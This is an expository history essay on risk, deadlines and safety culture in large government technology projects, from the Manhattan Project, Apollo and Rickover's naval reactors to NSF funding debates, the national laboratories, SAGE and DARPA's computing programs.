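At a small meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could fuse the nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided that only further experiments could rule out this danger.

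Hans Bethe did the first calculation and found that a bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Hot air emits X-rays, to which the atmosphere is transparent, so it loses energy faster than nitrogen fusion could replace it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Teller and two colleagues deliberately assumed that they fused very easily. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it. Their full report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion in the 1950s and found it less likely than Teller's group had assumed. Nobody had directly told Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, why the data mattered.

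Compton is often quoted as having accepted a specific risk of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, and later accounts differ on the number. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives slightly less than one in three million, while *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives slightly less than three in a million, about nine times as high. According to the second source, it is doubtful that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. Fermi's bets on the end of the world, shortly before the test, were a joke to ease the tension.

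The deadline affected a more ordinary risk, that of fallout. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that a postponement would have sent him into the talks without knowing whether he had a bomb. When thunderstorms crossed the site early on 16 July 1945, Groves delayed the test by only an hour and a half, although rain could have brought concentrated fallout down on nearby towns. The storms cleared in time, but fallout still landed on ranches to the northeast and burned the backs of cattle. The Army had soldiers and trucks ready for an evacuation but moved nobody.

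### The extra tubes at Hanford

Participants' recollections of the spare fuel tubes that rescued the first Hanford reactor differ from the usual account, which sets cautious DuPont engineers against impatient physicists. Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, explains that his colleague Eugene Wigner designed the reactor with 1,500 tubes because Compton had allowed him only 200 tons of uranium. More uranium was available by the time DuPont joined. Weinberg had heard that Fermi first suggested 2,004 tubes and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, credits another DuPont engineer, Hood Worthington, who followed normal chemical engineering practice and added a margin of one-third.

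Some of the project's scientists had worried about fission products that absorb neutrons. The physicist John Wheeler calculated that such a product would be a serious problem only if its absorption cross section, a measure of how readily it absorbs neutrons, was above about 150,000 barns. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, the DuPont chemist Dale Babcock recalled that the highest value then known was about 50,000 barns. The value for xenon-135 turned out to be about 3.5 million barns.

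Babcock and Graves had asked for the larger reactor because they thought the original would probably fall short of its design power. Their request came just in time, as the blocks for the reactor's shield were almost ready to ship, and the lost days were acceptable. According to Bankoff, the reactor settled at a steady output with about 1,950 tubes loaded. Half the margin would apparently not have been enough. The precaution looked slow but saved the schedule, contrary to the model's first assumption.

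### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Los Alamos scientists measured how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction by surrounding it with material that reflected neutrons back into it. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a core by hand, alone and at night. He dropped one onto the stack, the core went critical, and he died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep it from closing. When the screwdriver slipped, he knocked the shell away within a fraction of a second, stopping the reaction, but he died nine days later.

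The laboratory had taken more care with an earlier and more obviously dangerous experiment. In the Dragon tests of early 1945, physicists dropped a piece of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger stack, so that it became critical for an instant and then fell clear. They stood behind a concrete wall, but two bursts were larger than they expected and gave them modest doses of radiation. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, treats those bursts as warnings that managers ignored. After Daghlian's death, managers banned people from doing dangerous experiments alone. Slotin was therefore not alone during his accident, and seven other people were exposed to the radiation. After that accident, the laboratory finally stopped assembling cores by hand and waited until it had built equipment to do so by remote control.

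Malenfant wrote his paper as an incident report, with fifty years of hindsight, and found management negligent in both fatal cases. Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room with Slotin, was milder in his report a week after the accident. He thought the observers had agreed to the procedure by their silence and that Slotin had supplied wedges to keep the shell from dropping. But by Schreiber's account, the demonstration was improvised. A colleague asked to see one, and Slotin offered to do it "in about two minutes".

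Both accidents happened when the wartime deadline no longer applied but the laboratory's wartime working habits continued. Daghlian's accident came six days after Japan announced its surrender. Slotin gave his demonstration while the laboratory was preparing weapons for tests in the Pacific, but his demonstration was not necessary for them.

### Bravo, Kyshtym and Windscale

Alvin Graves, the colleague who had asked Slotin for the demonstration, survived and became scientific head of the American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. On 1 March 1954 his task force exploded a bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had treated lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, as nearly inert, but fast neutrons broke it apart and produced tritium, which fused and released far more energy.

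Graves and the military commander went ahead even though forecasts the night before showed the wind turning toward inhabited atolls. The Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away before much smaller tests in 1946, but in 1954 it evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders only two to three days after the explosion, when many had already suffered nausea or itching, burning skin. Radiation burns and hair loss appeared about two weeks after the explosion. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died that September. The designers had no idea how much risk they were taking with the yield, so they could not have weighed it against speed, as the model assumes they would. The decision about the wind was much closer to the trade-off in the model.

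The cooling system of a Soviet waste tank near Kyshtym failed, and the tank's instruments were faulty. The liquid evaporated, and on 29 September 1957 the dry salts left behind exploded with a force of at least 70 tons of TNT. Soviet authorities moved over 10,000 people, some more than a year later, without telling them why. They did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

Less than two weeks after Kyshtym, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, where Britain made plutonium. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to regain American cooperation on nuclear weapons. To raise output, managers had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans, and they later loaded lithium-magnesium cartridges to make tritium. Energy from neutrons also built up in the reactor's graphite, and operators periodically heated the graphite to release it. During one such heating, they thought the reactor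 was cooling too early and heated it again. Their instruments did not cover the hottest part, and they discovered the fire about two days later, on 10 October.

Filters on top of the chimneys spared Britain worse contamination. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them when construction was already under way, and staff called them "Cockcroft's Follies". They caught much of the radioactive dust, but iodine got through, and the government destroyed milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Like DuPont's tubes, the filters helped in an accident that nobody had specifically predicted. Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report for fear of alarming the Americans.

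### Apollo 1 and the N1

On 27 January 1967 the crew of Apollo 1 were rehearsing a countdown in a sealed cabin filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. A spark, probably from faulty wiring, started a fire that killed all three. The inner hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket carried no fuel.

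General Electric, NASA's consultant on the program, had warned the agency about fire. In September 1966 the company's Hilliard Paige wrote to Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft in Houston. Shea replied that his engineers thought they had enough margin to prevent a fire, but that there would be problems if one started. Mercury and Gemini crews had made sixteen flights in cabins filled with oxygen without a fire, which made the danger seem smaller than it was.

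After the fire, engineers designed a hatch that opened outward within seconds, replaced flammable materials and covered exposed wiring. They also filled the cabin with 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen while it was on the launch pad. No crew flew for 21 months. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare, partly because other parts of the program had been late too and used the pause to catch up.

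The Soviet Union started a lunar landing project three years after Kennedy's announcement, with less money. The first stage of its N1 rocket had thirty engines. If each engine had a 99 percent chance of working, all thirty would work only 74 percent of the time. The rocket could fly without a few of them, but one failing engine could damage its neighbors. Some of the valves worked only once, so engineers could not test the engines they were going to fly. Instead, they test-fired two from each batch of six and trusted the other four. Leonid Voskresensky, who ran testing for the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, wanted a stand for firing the whole first stage on the ground. Korolev refused because of the cost and the delay.

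All four launches of the Soviet N1 moon rocket between 1969 and 1972 failed while the first stage was firing. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad on 3 July 1969, seventeen days before Apollo 11 landed. NASA also flew its first Saturn V with every stage live, but it had fired the first stage on the ground beforehand. Without such a test, Soviet engineers had to find the faults in flight, losing a rocket each time, and the government canceled the project in 1974.

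### Rickover's naval reactors

Hyman Rickover built the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, for a Navy that wanted to be first. In 1949 he took charge of naval reactors at both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled the country's reactor work. He could ask for something as a naval officer and approve it as a commission official. His two posts also made a single office responsible for each reactor's design, construction, operation, repair and disposal. An engineer who approved a weak part could expect the same office to deal with the consequences years later.

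Like Groves, Rickover overlapped research and construction. He built a full-sized copy of the submarine's power plant in the Idaho desert while the shipyard was working on *Nautilus*. In 1953 the land-based plant ran at full power for as long as an Atlantic crossing would take, and the crew trained on it. Rickover still put safety before the schedule when the two conflicted. In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst on *Nautilus*, and investigators found that the shipyard had fitted a weaker type of pipe than the design required. No one could be sure where else it had used the wrong type, so Rickover had the suspect piping replaced. The submarine first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

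Westinghouse and General Electric designed the reactors in government laboratories, but Rickover's representatives worked on site and reported directly to him. He required contractors to take responsibility in writing for their recommendations. He interviewed every officer candidate himself, often trying to unsettle them to see how they thought under pressure. Officers then spent about a year in classrooms and at land-based reactors before serving on a nuclear ship.

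Rickover retired unwillingly in 1982, aged 82. President Reagan then signed an order that preserved the dual post and gave each later director an eight-year term, and Congress made the arrangement law in 1984. A director who serves eight years is likely to see the results of his own decisions, and a single administration cannot easily wait for his term to end.

By 2003 the U.S. Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the true rate were about one accident per 1,700 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of a record this clean. The Soviet Navy's record makes luck a less likely explanation. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight of the crew within weeks, and the Soviets had several other serious reactor accidents.

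### What NASA could learn, and what critics saw

In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a deadline had added to the pressure on NASA. The agency had promised to finish the core of the space station by 19 February 2004 and had distributed a screen saver that counted down the days.

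The board compared NASA with Rickover's organization, Naval Reactors, which kept technical decisions away from the people responsible for cost and schedule, encouraged minority opinions and had several routes for reporting bad news. Naval Reactors had also trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of NASA's 1986 *Challenger* accident. The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control requirements and any exceptions to them. The Navy had an advantage in this comparison, though, because its crews run many similar reactors every day, while each shuttle flight was still close to an experiment.

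The safety record also counts only reactor accidents, so it excludes the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. A pipe joint had probably failed. The reactor shut down, and rules written to protect the plant made it hard to restore power quickly enough to drive the submarine to the surface. Rickover's office later changed the restart procedure.

Critics also objected to the expense. Rickover wanted nuclear power for the Navy's major surface ships as well, but the Navy eventually limited it mostly to submarines and aircraft carriers because of the cost. He dropped a sodium-cooled reactor design after leaks on the submarine *Seawolf* and kept to reactors cooled by pressurized water. This made the fleet reliable but gave rival designs little chance. His power was also personal, because he relied on friends in Congress to overrule the Navy, which had twice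 passed him over for promotion. Although he policed contractors, he took gifts worth more than $60,000 from one of them, General Dynamics, and the Navy Secretary censured him for it in 1985.

The safety record has lasted more than forty years under Rickover's successors, so it did not depend on his personality alone. They inherited a proven type of reactor, and the Navy could usually wait for the next ship. Korolev had neither advantage when he decided against the test stand.

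## What remained after the war: research funding, national laboratories and computers

Rickover built his reactors through the Atomic Energy Commission and its contractor-run laboratories, both of which grew out of the war. In 1945 neither existed in permanent form. Vannevar Bush's research agency, OSRD, was about to close, Groves's organization was temporary, and the federal government had not decided whether to keep funding science in peacetime.

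### Bush against Kilgore

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, introduced bills in 1942, 1943 and 1945 to create a science agency (Mazuzan 1994, *The National Science Foundation*). The agency would answer to elected officials, fund applied as well as basic research, include the social sciences and spread its money around the country. Bush agreed that federal support should continue, but he wanted scientists to control it. He arranged for Roosevelt to ask him for a report, and on the day the White House released it, Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill with similar proposals.

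In that report, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), Bush proposed a foundation that would fund universities and research institutes but run no laboratories of its own. The universities and institutes would choose their own staff, methods and subjects. The president would pick nine unpaid members from outside the government, and they would appoint the director. The foundation could promise money for five years or more, because Bush thought research stopped being basic if the sponsor expected quick results. Audits and annual budgets would keep the foundation answerable to the president and Congress.

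Much of this came from OSRD, which had also repaid costs without competitive bidding. Bush's patent rule, like the clause OSRD had offered to companies, would normally let the institution keep its inventions, but it would give the government a free license for all its own purposes, not only defense. Kilgore complained that this gave away ideas the public had paid for. Bush worried that government control of patents would give companies less reason to develop the inventions, according to *Whose Drugs Are These?* in Issues in Science and Technology.

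| Question | Kilgore | Bush | The 1950 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the director? | The president | A board of members from outside government | The president, who also appoints the 24-member board |
| What research? | Basic and applied, including social science | Basic research, medicine and long-range military work | Mainly basic research, with a vague reference to "other sciences" |
| Who gets the money? | All regions | The best scientists, wherever they are | Anyone, without "undue concentration" |
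| Who owns patents? | The government | Usually the research institution | A vague compromise |

In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan. It put the agency under 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year, and an executive committee of nine that would normally choose the director. President Truman vetoed it, objecting that the agency would be "divorced from control by the people" (Truman Library, 1947). He also pointed out that most of the members would work for institutions that could apply for the agency's grants, so people would suspect favoritism however honest the members were. Bush's wartime committee had the same conflict of interest, since the president of MIT sat on it and MIT ran its largest laboratory, but this was easier to accept in an emergency than in a permanent agency.

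On 10 May 1950, Truman signed a compromise bill creating the National Science Foundation (NSF). Bush largely got his way on what it would fund and Kilgore on who would appoint its head.

### Who paid in the meantime

Neither the Army nor the Navy wanted to lose its scientists while Congress argued. In 1946 the Navy got legal authority for an Office of Naval Research. An admiral headed it, but a civilian chief scientist ran the research program. The office paid for much unclassified work with little connection to ships, let researchers publish, and asked eminent scientists to judge proposals. The Atomic Energy Commission took over physics research along with the bomb plants in January 1947, and the National Institute of Health took over OSRD's medical contracts.

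The Navy found a way to keep its codebreaking engineers after the war. Two of them founded Engineering Research Associates in Minnesota in January 1946, and the Navy moved its own computing laboratory to St. Paul to join them. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's study of federal support for computing, describes this as privatizing a wartime organization. In 1951 the company gave Seymour Cray, later the best-known designer of supercomputers, his first job.

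When the NSF opened, it was small compared with the agencies already funding research. Bush had asked for $33.5 million in the first year, but its first real budget, for fiscal 1952, was $3.5 million, about three times what the Navy had been spending each year on a single computer at MIT. Its first director, Alan Waterman, had been the Navy office's chief scientist, and he brought several of its managers and methods with him. The president's budget staff wanted him to evaluate other agencies' research programs, as the law allowed, but he avoided it because the older agencies would have resented the scrutiny.

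Bush had insisted, according to the National Academies, that no organization with other main duties should control research. But because of the delay, most federal money for basic research five years later came from agencies whose main work was weapons, ships or medicine.

### The bargain and its critics

Under the postwar bargain, the public paid scientists to produce knowledge and train students, while mostly letting them judge each other's work and choose their own questions. AEI's *To reshape federal science funding, lawmakers should look to the past* describes Bush's side of the bargain as "support without control."

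Some historians doubt that scientists who took military money kept control of their research. Paul Forman argued in 1987 that this money had turned American physics toward devices and techniques the armed services could use, while physicists still believed they chose their own direction. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. Stuart Leslie made a similar case in 1993 about MIT and Stanford, where defense contracts shaped both teaching and research in engineering departments. The historian Daniel Kevles replied that there was no undistorted physics to compare with, since sponsors and circumstances always influence what scientists do.

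The evidence from computing partly supports the critics. In 1949 the MIT computer alone took nearly 65 percent of the Navy office's budget for mathematics. The National Research Council concludes that in the 1950s the needs of government agencies drove the field, with little high-level input from computer scientists. The economist Kenneth Flamm reports in *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* that the Defense Department still supplied more than half of federal money for basic computer research in the early 1970s, though its share had fallen to about 20 percent by 1999. These figures show that the field depended on military money, but not that the money distorted its research. Measuring distortion would require knowing what the same people would have studied with the same money from a civilian sponsor. The NSF's first budget suggests that a civilian sponsor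 would have offered far less.

Political control became the more urgent worry in 2025, when the Trump administration canceled grants that the NSF had already awarded. In a message released under freedom of information law, Zachary Terrell, who worked with the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, wrote on 19 May 2025 that the White House had just sent him a list of misinformation-related grants to end. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* compares this with testimony by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that the White House was "not involved in which proposals get funding". A spokesperson said Kratsios was speaking only for his own office. Democracy Forward, the group that obtained the records, has often sued the administration, but the White House's role is explicit in the message.

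The administration also wanted a much smaller agency. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the administration requested $4 billion for fiscal 2027, a 54 percent cut, and that a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a 20 percent cut. *FY27 Science Budget* (Finkelstein, 2026) summarizes the administration's stated reason: the government had spread research money across too many aims and should concentrate on five, including AI and other emerging technologies, energy and national security. The administration also proposed closing the social science directorate, whose place in the agency Congress had left vague in 1950. Congress had still not settled the amount, and a stopgap budget was due to run out on 11 December 2026, according to an advocacy group's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

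Congress controlled the size of the NSF's research budget but not how it was divided. Widder (2026), in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition*, finds that the agency's research account was $7.18 billion in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Over that period the newer directorate for technology and partnerships (TIP) grew by 46 percent, while the six traditional research directorates lost a combined 16 percent. Congress had said that none should fall by more than 5 percent. The shift is toward the practical research that Kilgore wanted. Widder has spent his career arguing for the agency, but his comparison rests on budget figures.

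Bush's foundation would have given a president less direct power over grants, because its director would have answered to a board, but it would not have protected the funding itself. Bush's first principle was stable funding over many years, which he expected Congress to provide as it came to value research more. In 2025 and 2026, that stability depended on how much Congress valued research and on whether the administration spent the money as Congress intended.

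### The national laboratories

Groves had meant the University of California's contract for Los Alamos to be temporary. After the war the Atomic Energy Commission made such contracts the basis of a permanent system. The government owned the land, buildings and equipment, and a university or company ran the site and employed the staff, outside civil service pay rules. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006. The commission turned the wartime sites at Chicago and Oak Ridge into general laboratories, helped a group of universities set up Brookhaven on Long Island, and in 1952 opened Livermore in California as a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. The Energy Department now has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them.

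Apollo's managers could close their program after the landings, but a laboratory with thousands of permanent staff and a reactor or accelerator needs new work when its original project ends. Oak Ridge, where the Army had built a pilot reactor for making plutonium, moved on to civilian reactors and medical isotopes, and in the 1970s to energy conservation and environmental research. The weapons laboratories faced a major change in 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear bombs. The Department of Energy assigned them to show by computer simulation that the old bombs would still work, which made their long experience with supercomputers more valuable. More recently, the laboratories have taken on the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to their research.

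Critics see this adaptation as drift, and they also complain that Washington supervises the laboratories too closely. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, made both criticisms. It told the laboratories to concentrate on a few public missions and not to treat helping industry as a separate mission. It also blamed Congress and the Department of Energy for supervising the laboratories in too much detail, and proposed transferring them to a nonprofit corporation, which the government declined to do. The two problems reinforce each other. If a laboratory has no single product, officials cannot judge it by whether the product works, so they check its procedures instead, and each security lapse or contaminated site gives them reason to add more procedures.

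Laboratories that the government ran directly, rather than through a contractor, were even more exposed to political pressure. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal authority on measurement, built its own computer in 1950 when a commercial order ran late, and other agencies used it to learn programming. The bureau was then drawn into a political dispute over a car battery additive. It lost much of its research money and, as a result, its place in computing.

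Evidence on how much technology the laboratories passed to companies depends on what one counts. In the 1980s Congress made it easier for the laboratories to license inventions and sign joint research agreements with companies. Official reports often called the results disappointing. But the economists Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner found in 2001 that the laboratories had caught up with universities in patents per research dollar, and that other inventors cited their patents at least as often as before. Patent counts also miss most of what the laboratories passed on to the computer industry. The laboratories bought the industry's machines, and according to the National Research Council, they wrote much of the operating and mathematical software for supercomputers, and the head of IBM's Applied Science Department came straight from Oak Ridge in 1949.

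### ENIAC, Whirlwind and SAGE

In 1943 the Army could not calculate artillery firing tables fast enough, so it agreed to pay for ENIAC, an electronic machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, at the University of Pennsylvania. ENIAC began running late in 1945, after the fighting had ended, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Britain had built Colossus earlier, but for codebreaking, and kept it secret. Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) quotes the historian Matthew Hersch as saying that without American government support "the digital electronic computer would not exist". This is probably too strong. Flamm's earlier book, *Creating the Computer*, describes several prewar efforts, including an electronic calculator that engineers at National Cash Register had built by 1940 and an electronic adder at Iowa State. Private inventors would probably have built a computer anyway,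 but later and with less money.

Whirlwind, the MIT computer that took up so much of the Navy's mathematics budget, started in 1944 as part of a flight simulator. By early 1946 Jay Forrester, who led the computer work, had decided to build a general-purpose digital machine fast enough to respond to events as they happened. He first estimated the cost at $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 the estimate was almost $3 million. The Navy planned to cut the project's annual budget for 1951 from $1.15 million to $250,000.

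The Air Force rescued Whirlwind. After the Soviet bomb test of 1949, George Valley, an MIT physicist, wanted to track bombers by combining reports from many radars, as Dowding had done with telephones and a filter room. Whirlwind could do this electronically. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to design the system, called SAGE, and ran the laboratory as loosely as the wartime Radiation Laboratory. Norman Taylor, one of the designers, recalled that the team built a large new memory without asking the steering committee, using "a pocket of money" for advanced research.

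The Navy and Air Force together spent $17.4 million on Whirlwind, about twenty times Forrester's first estimate. Its best-known result was magnetic-core memory, which stored data in tiny magnetized rings and was the main form of computer memory until 1973. MIT earned $25 million in royalties on sales of this memory outside the government.

SAGE itself was far larger. The Air Force finished its 23 centers in 1963 at an estimated cost of $8 billion to $12 billion, more than three times the Manhattan Project's total before adjusting for inflation. The system was a technical success, but it was largely obsolete by then because the main threat was missiles, which it could not stop. The computer industry still benefited greatly. IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned over $500 million, about $9 million a machine. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 of its employees worked on the project. IBM later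 used the experience in SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964. The nonprofit company that wrote SAGE's software chose not to match outside salary offers. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers.

### The state as funder and as first customer

The US government helped the computer industry by paying for research and by buying machines before anyone else would. The same office often did both. A research contract covers costs even if the research fails, whereas a buyer pays only for a machine that works. But the prospect of a sale can lead a company to spend its own money on design and a factory.

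The federal government's share of the computer industry's research spending fell steeply after the 1950s. Flamm estimates that the government paid for perhaps 60 percent of computer makers' research and development in the 1950s and about a third by the mid-1960s. The share fell to 13 percent in 1980 and 0.4 percent in 1997. IBM's own figures show a similar early decline, from more than half of its research on federal contracts in the 1950s to about 35 percent in 1963. Flamm warns that the statistics for the 1990s may be distorted, because surveys classify a whole company by its main business and IBM was moving from hardware into software and services. In universities, the federal share of mathematics and computing research stayed between 65 and 75 percent from the mid-1980s on. That money also paid to train researchers, and the number of computer science doctorates awarded by American universities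 rose from 19 in 1966 to over 900 in 1995.

The weapons laboratories were the most persistent customers for computers. IBM built its 701 in the early 1950s partly because Los Alamos and Livermore had each promised to buy at least one. In 1955 Livermore asked for a machine so fast that bidders had to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, which advanced the technology before anyone had built the machine. The laboratories also bought the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer. Its maker had developed it without the commission's money, so the laboratories contributed to its development only as prospective buyers.

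Integrated circuits, which put a whole circuit on one chip, are the clearest case of the government helping a technology by buying it, with little funding for its development. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented them largely at company expense, but the chips were costly and unproven. In 1962 NASA chose Fairchild's for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose chips for its Minuteman II missile. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes a judgment that these two decisions moved the chips into large-scale production. Apollo used 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. That comes to $4 million to $6 million of a $25.8 billion program. The order mattered because NASA needed light, reliable electronics badly enough to pay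 more than ordinary customers would, and because the chips' use in Apollo made them easier to sell to others.

Most of these examples are successes. The National Research Council chose its cases to illustrate what federal support can do, and it says that measuring the benefits is difficult or even impossible. Flamm also lists failures. The Pentagon spent about a billion dollars on a program for very fast chips that produced little, and its Ada programming language found few users outside defense. By then commercial buyers mainly drove the industry, and companies had less reason to follow a military specification. In the 1950s, by contrast, the Air Force provided over half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing. AI companies already sell to millions of private customers, so a government that tried to steer them by placing orders would have much less influence than the Air Force had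 over IBM.

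## DARPA and Bell Labs: research without a single end product

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of American computer science from the 1960s on, and Bell Labs invented the transistor that later computers used. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and buys research from outside teams on temporary contracts. Bell Labs employed its own scientists, often for their whole careers, inside a telephone company that needed their results.

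### From an idea to a finished program

President Eisenhower's government created DARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The agency was called ARPA until 1972 and again from 1993 to 1996. About 100 program managers run some 250 programs. Each manager chooses, funds, redirects and ends research projects on his or her own judgment. Most come from universities, companies or the armed services and leave after three to five years. The short term gives them a reason to start quickly, and their successors have little personal stake in keeping a weak program alive.

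A manager with an idea visits laboratories, holds workshops and pays for small studies to see whether the idea is plausible. The manager must then persuade the head of the office and the agency's director. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a list of questions for these discussions that managers still use. The table applies the questions to the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. The answers are a reconstruction, because the agency started the network before Heilmeier arrived.

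| Heilmeier's question | Answer for the ARPANET, around 1968 |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Let researchers at one site use computers at another |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They need a separate terminal and telephone line for each distant computer |
| What is new, and why will it work? | Messages travel in small packets that share the same lines; a 1965 trial had linked two distant computers but found ordinary telephone connections too slow |
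| Who cares? | The agency itself, because each of its contractors was asking for its own expensive computer |
| What are the risks? | Long delays, and sites that refuse to share their machines |
| What will it cost, and how long will it take? | About $1 million for the first equipment, and about a year |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Four working sites first, then a national network |

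Once the director approves a program, the manager publishes a call for proposals. Outside experts may comment, but the manager decides which teams to recommend and does not have to follow the experts' average score. Contracts run in phases, with a technical test at the end of each. Between tests, the manager visits the teams and moves money toward the ones making progress. Teams that fail a test can lose their funding, and the manager can end the whole program early. DARPA does not buy equipment in quantity, so if the technology works, a military service or a company has to take it over, and many technically successful programs are never taken over.

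Passing the test does not guarantee more money either. In 1971 the agency set a five-year target for computers that could recognize continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary with less than 10 percent error. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976, but the agency declined to fund a second phase, partly because the systems were too slow and handled only very restricted sentences. It did not return to speech recognition on that scale until 1984.

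### Licklider's office and the ARPANET

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, took charge of the agency's computing research in October 1962. At the time, most computers processed jobs in batches and returned the results hours later. Licklider had proposed in a 1960 essay that people and computers work through problems together in real time. The Pentagon wanted research on military command and had given his office a surplus computer from the SAGE air defense system. Licklider argued that commanders and scientists needed the same kind of interactive machine, and he put most of his budget of around $10 million a year into universities and similar laboratories. MIT received about $2 million to start a large project on time-sharing, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves.

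Licklider mostly chose people he already knew, without open competition. This sped up decisions and built a community that shared his aims, but it also concentrated the money at a few places, as Vannevar Bush's wartime agency had done. Licklider left in 1964, and his successors kept to his plan.

Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966, had three terminals beside his desk at the Pentagon, each connected to a different contractor's computer. By his own account, he needed about twenty minutes to get $1 million from the agency's director, Charles Herzfeld, for a network to connect the computers. Taylor wanted Lawrence Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to build it. Roberts refused until Herzfeld reminded the laboratory's head that the agency supplied about half of the laboratory's money.

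Some contractors did not want strangers using their machines or their staff's time. Wesley Clark, a computer designer, suggested putting a small separate computer at each site to handle the network traffic, so that each site had to write software for only one connection. Apollo's managers had similarly simplified the connection between rocket and spacecraft by limiting it to about 100 wires. The engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman won the contract in December 1968 and delivered the first machine to the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969. The network connected four sites by the end of the year.

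Paul Baran at RAND and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, not the agency, independently came up with packet switching. Davies's group built a network on its own site but never got the money for a national one. The agency had the money and contractors it could press to join a network.

DARPA had trouble finding a new operator for the ARPANET. In the early 1970s Roberts offered the network to AT&T, which declined, and in 1975 the Defense Communications Agency took over its operation. Meanwhile, Robert Kahn, who had worked on the first network machines, and Vinton Cerf designed rules that let separate networks exchange data. The ARPANET switched to these rules in 1983. DARPA also paid programmers at Berkeley to build the rules into Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs had created, and universities spread the software widely.

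### Strategic Computing

In the same year, the agency tried to produce machine intelligence on a schedule. According to *Strategic Computing*, a history of the program of the same name, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion from 1983 to 1993 under an integrated plan for chips, computer architecture and AI software. The program aimed to advance a whole research front, whereas most large technology programs aim to build one machine.

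Kahn, by then head of the computing office, conceived the Strategic Computing Initiative. Roland and Shiman (2002) say that he wanted "a source of patronage for his professional family". He needed a rationale that politicians would accept, and Japan's new Fifth Generation computer project helped provide one. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted applications that Congress and the services could see. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the three applications chosen: self-driving vehicles for the Army, software to help the Navy manage battles, and an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots.

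The plan divided the work into layers. Better chips would make faster computers, faster computers would run better programs for vision, speech and reasoning, and military applications would use those programs. Each layer depended on the one below it, and when general-purpose reasoning software did not arrive on time, the teams building applications wrote much of their own. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, two years into a ten-year plan. NASA had coordinated Apollo's interdependent parts through control boards and a strong central office, but DARPA had only short-term managers, each with their own contractors.

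In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometer at walking pace, and by 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometers an hour on a prepared route. Shadows and mud still caused errors, and DARPA wound the project down at the end of the decade. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, used DARPA money to train a small neural network, a program that learns from examples, to steer the university's van. Later self-driving cars relied heavily on much larger networks of this kind, which needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1989.

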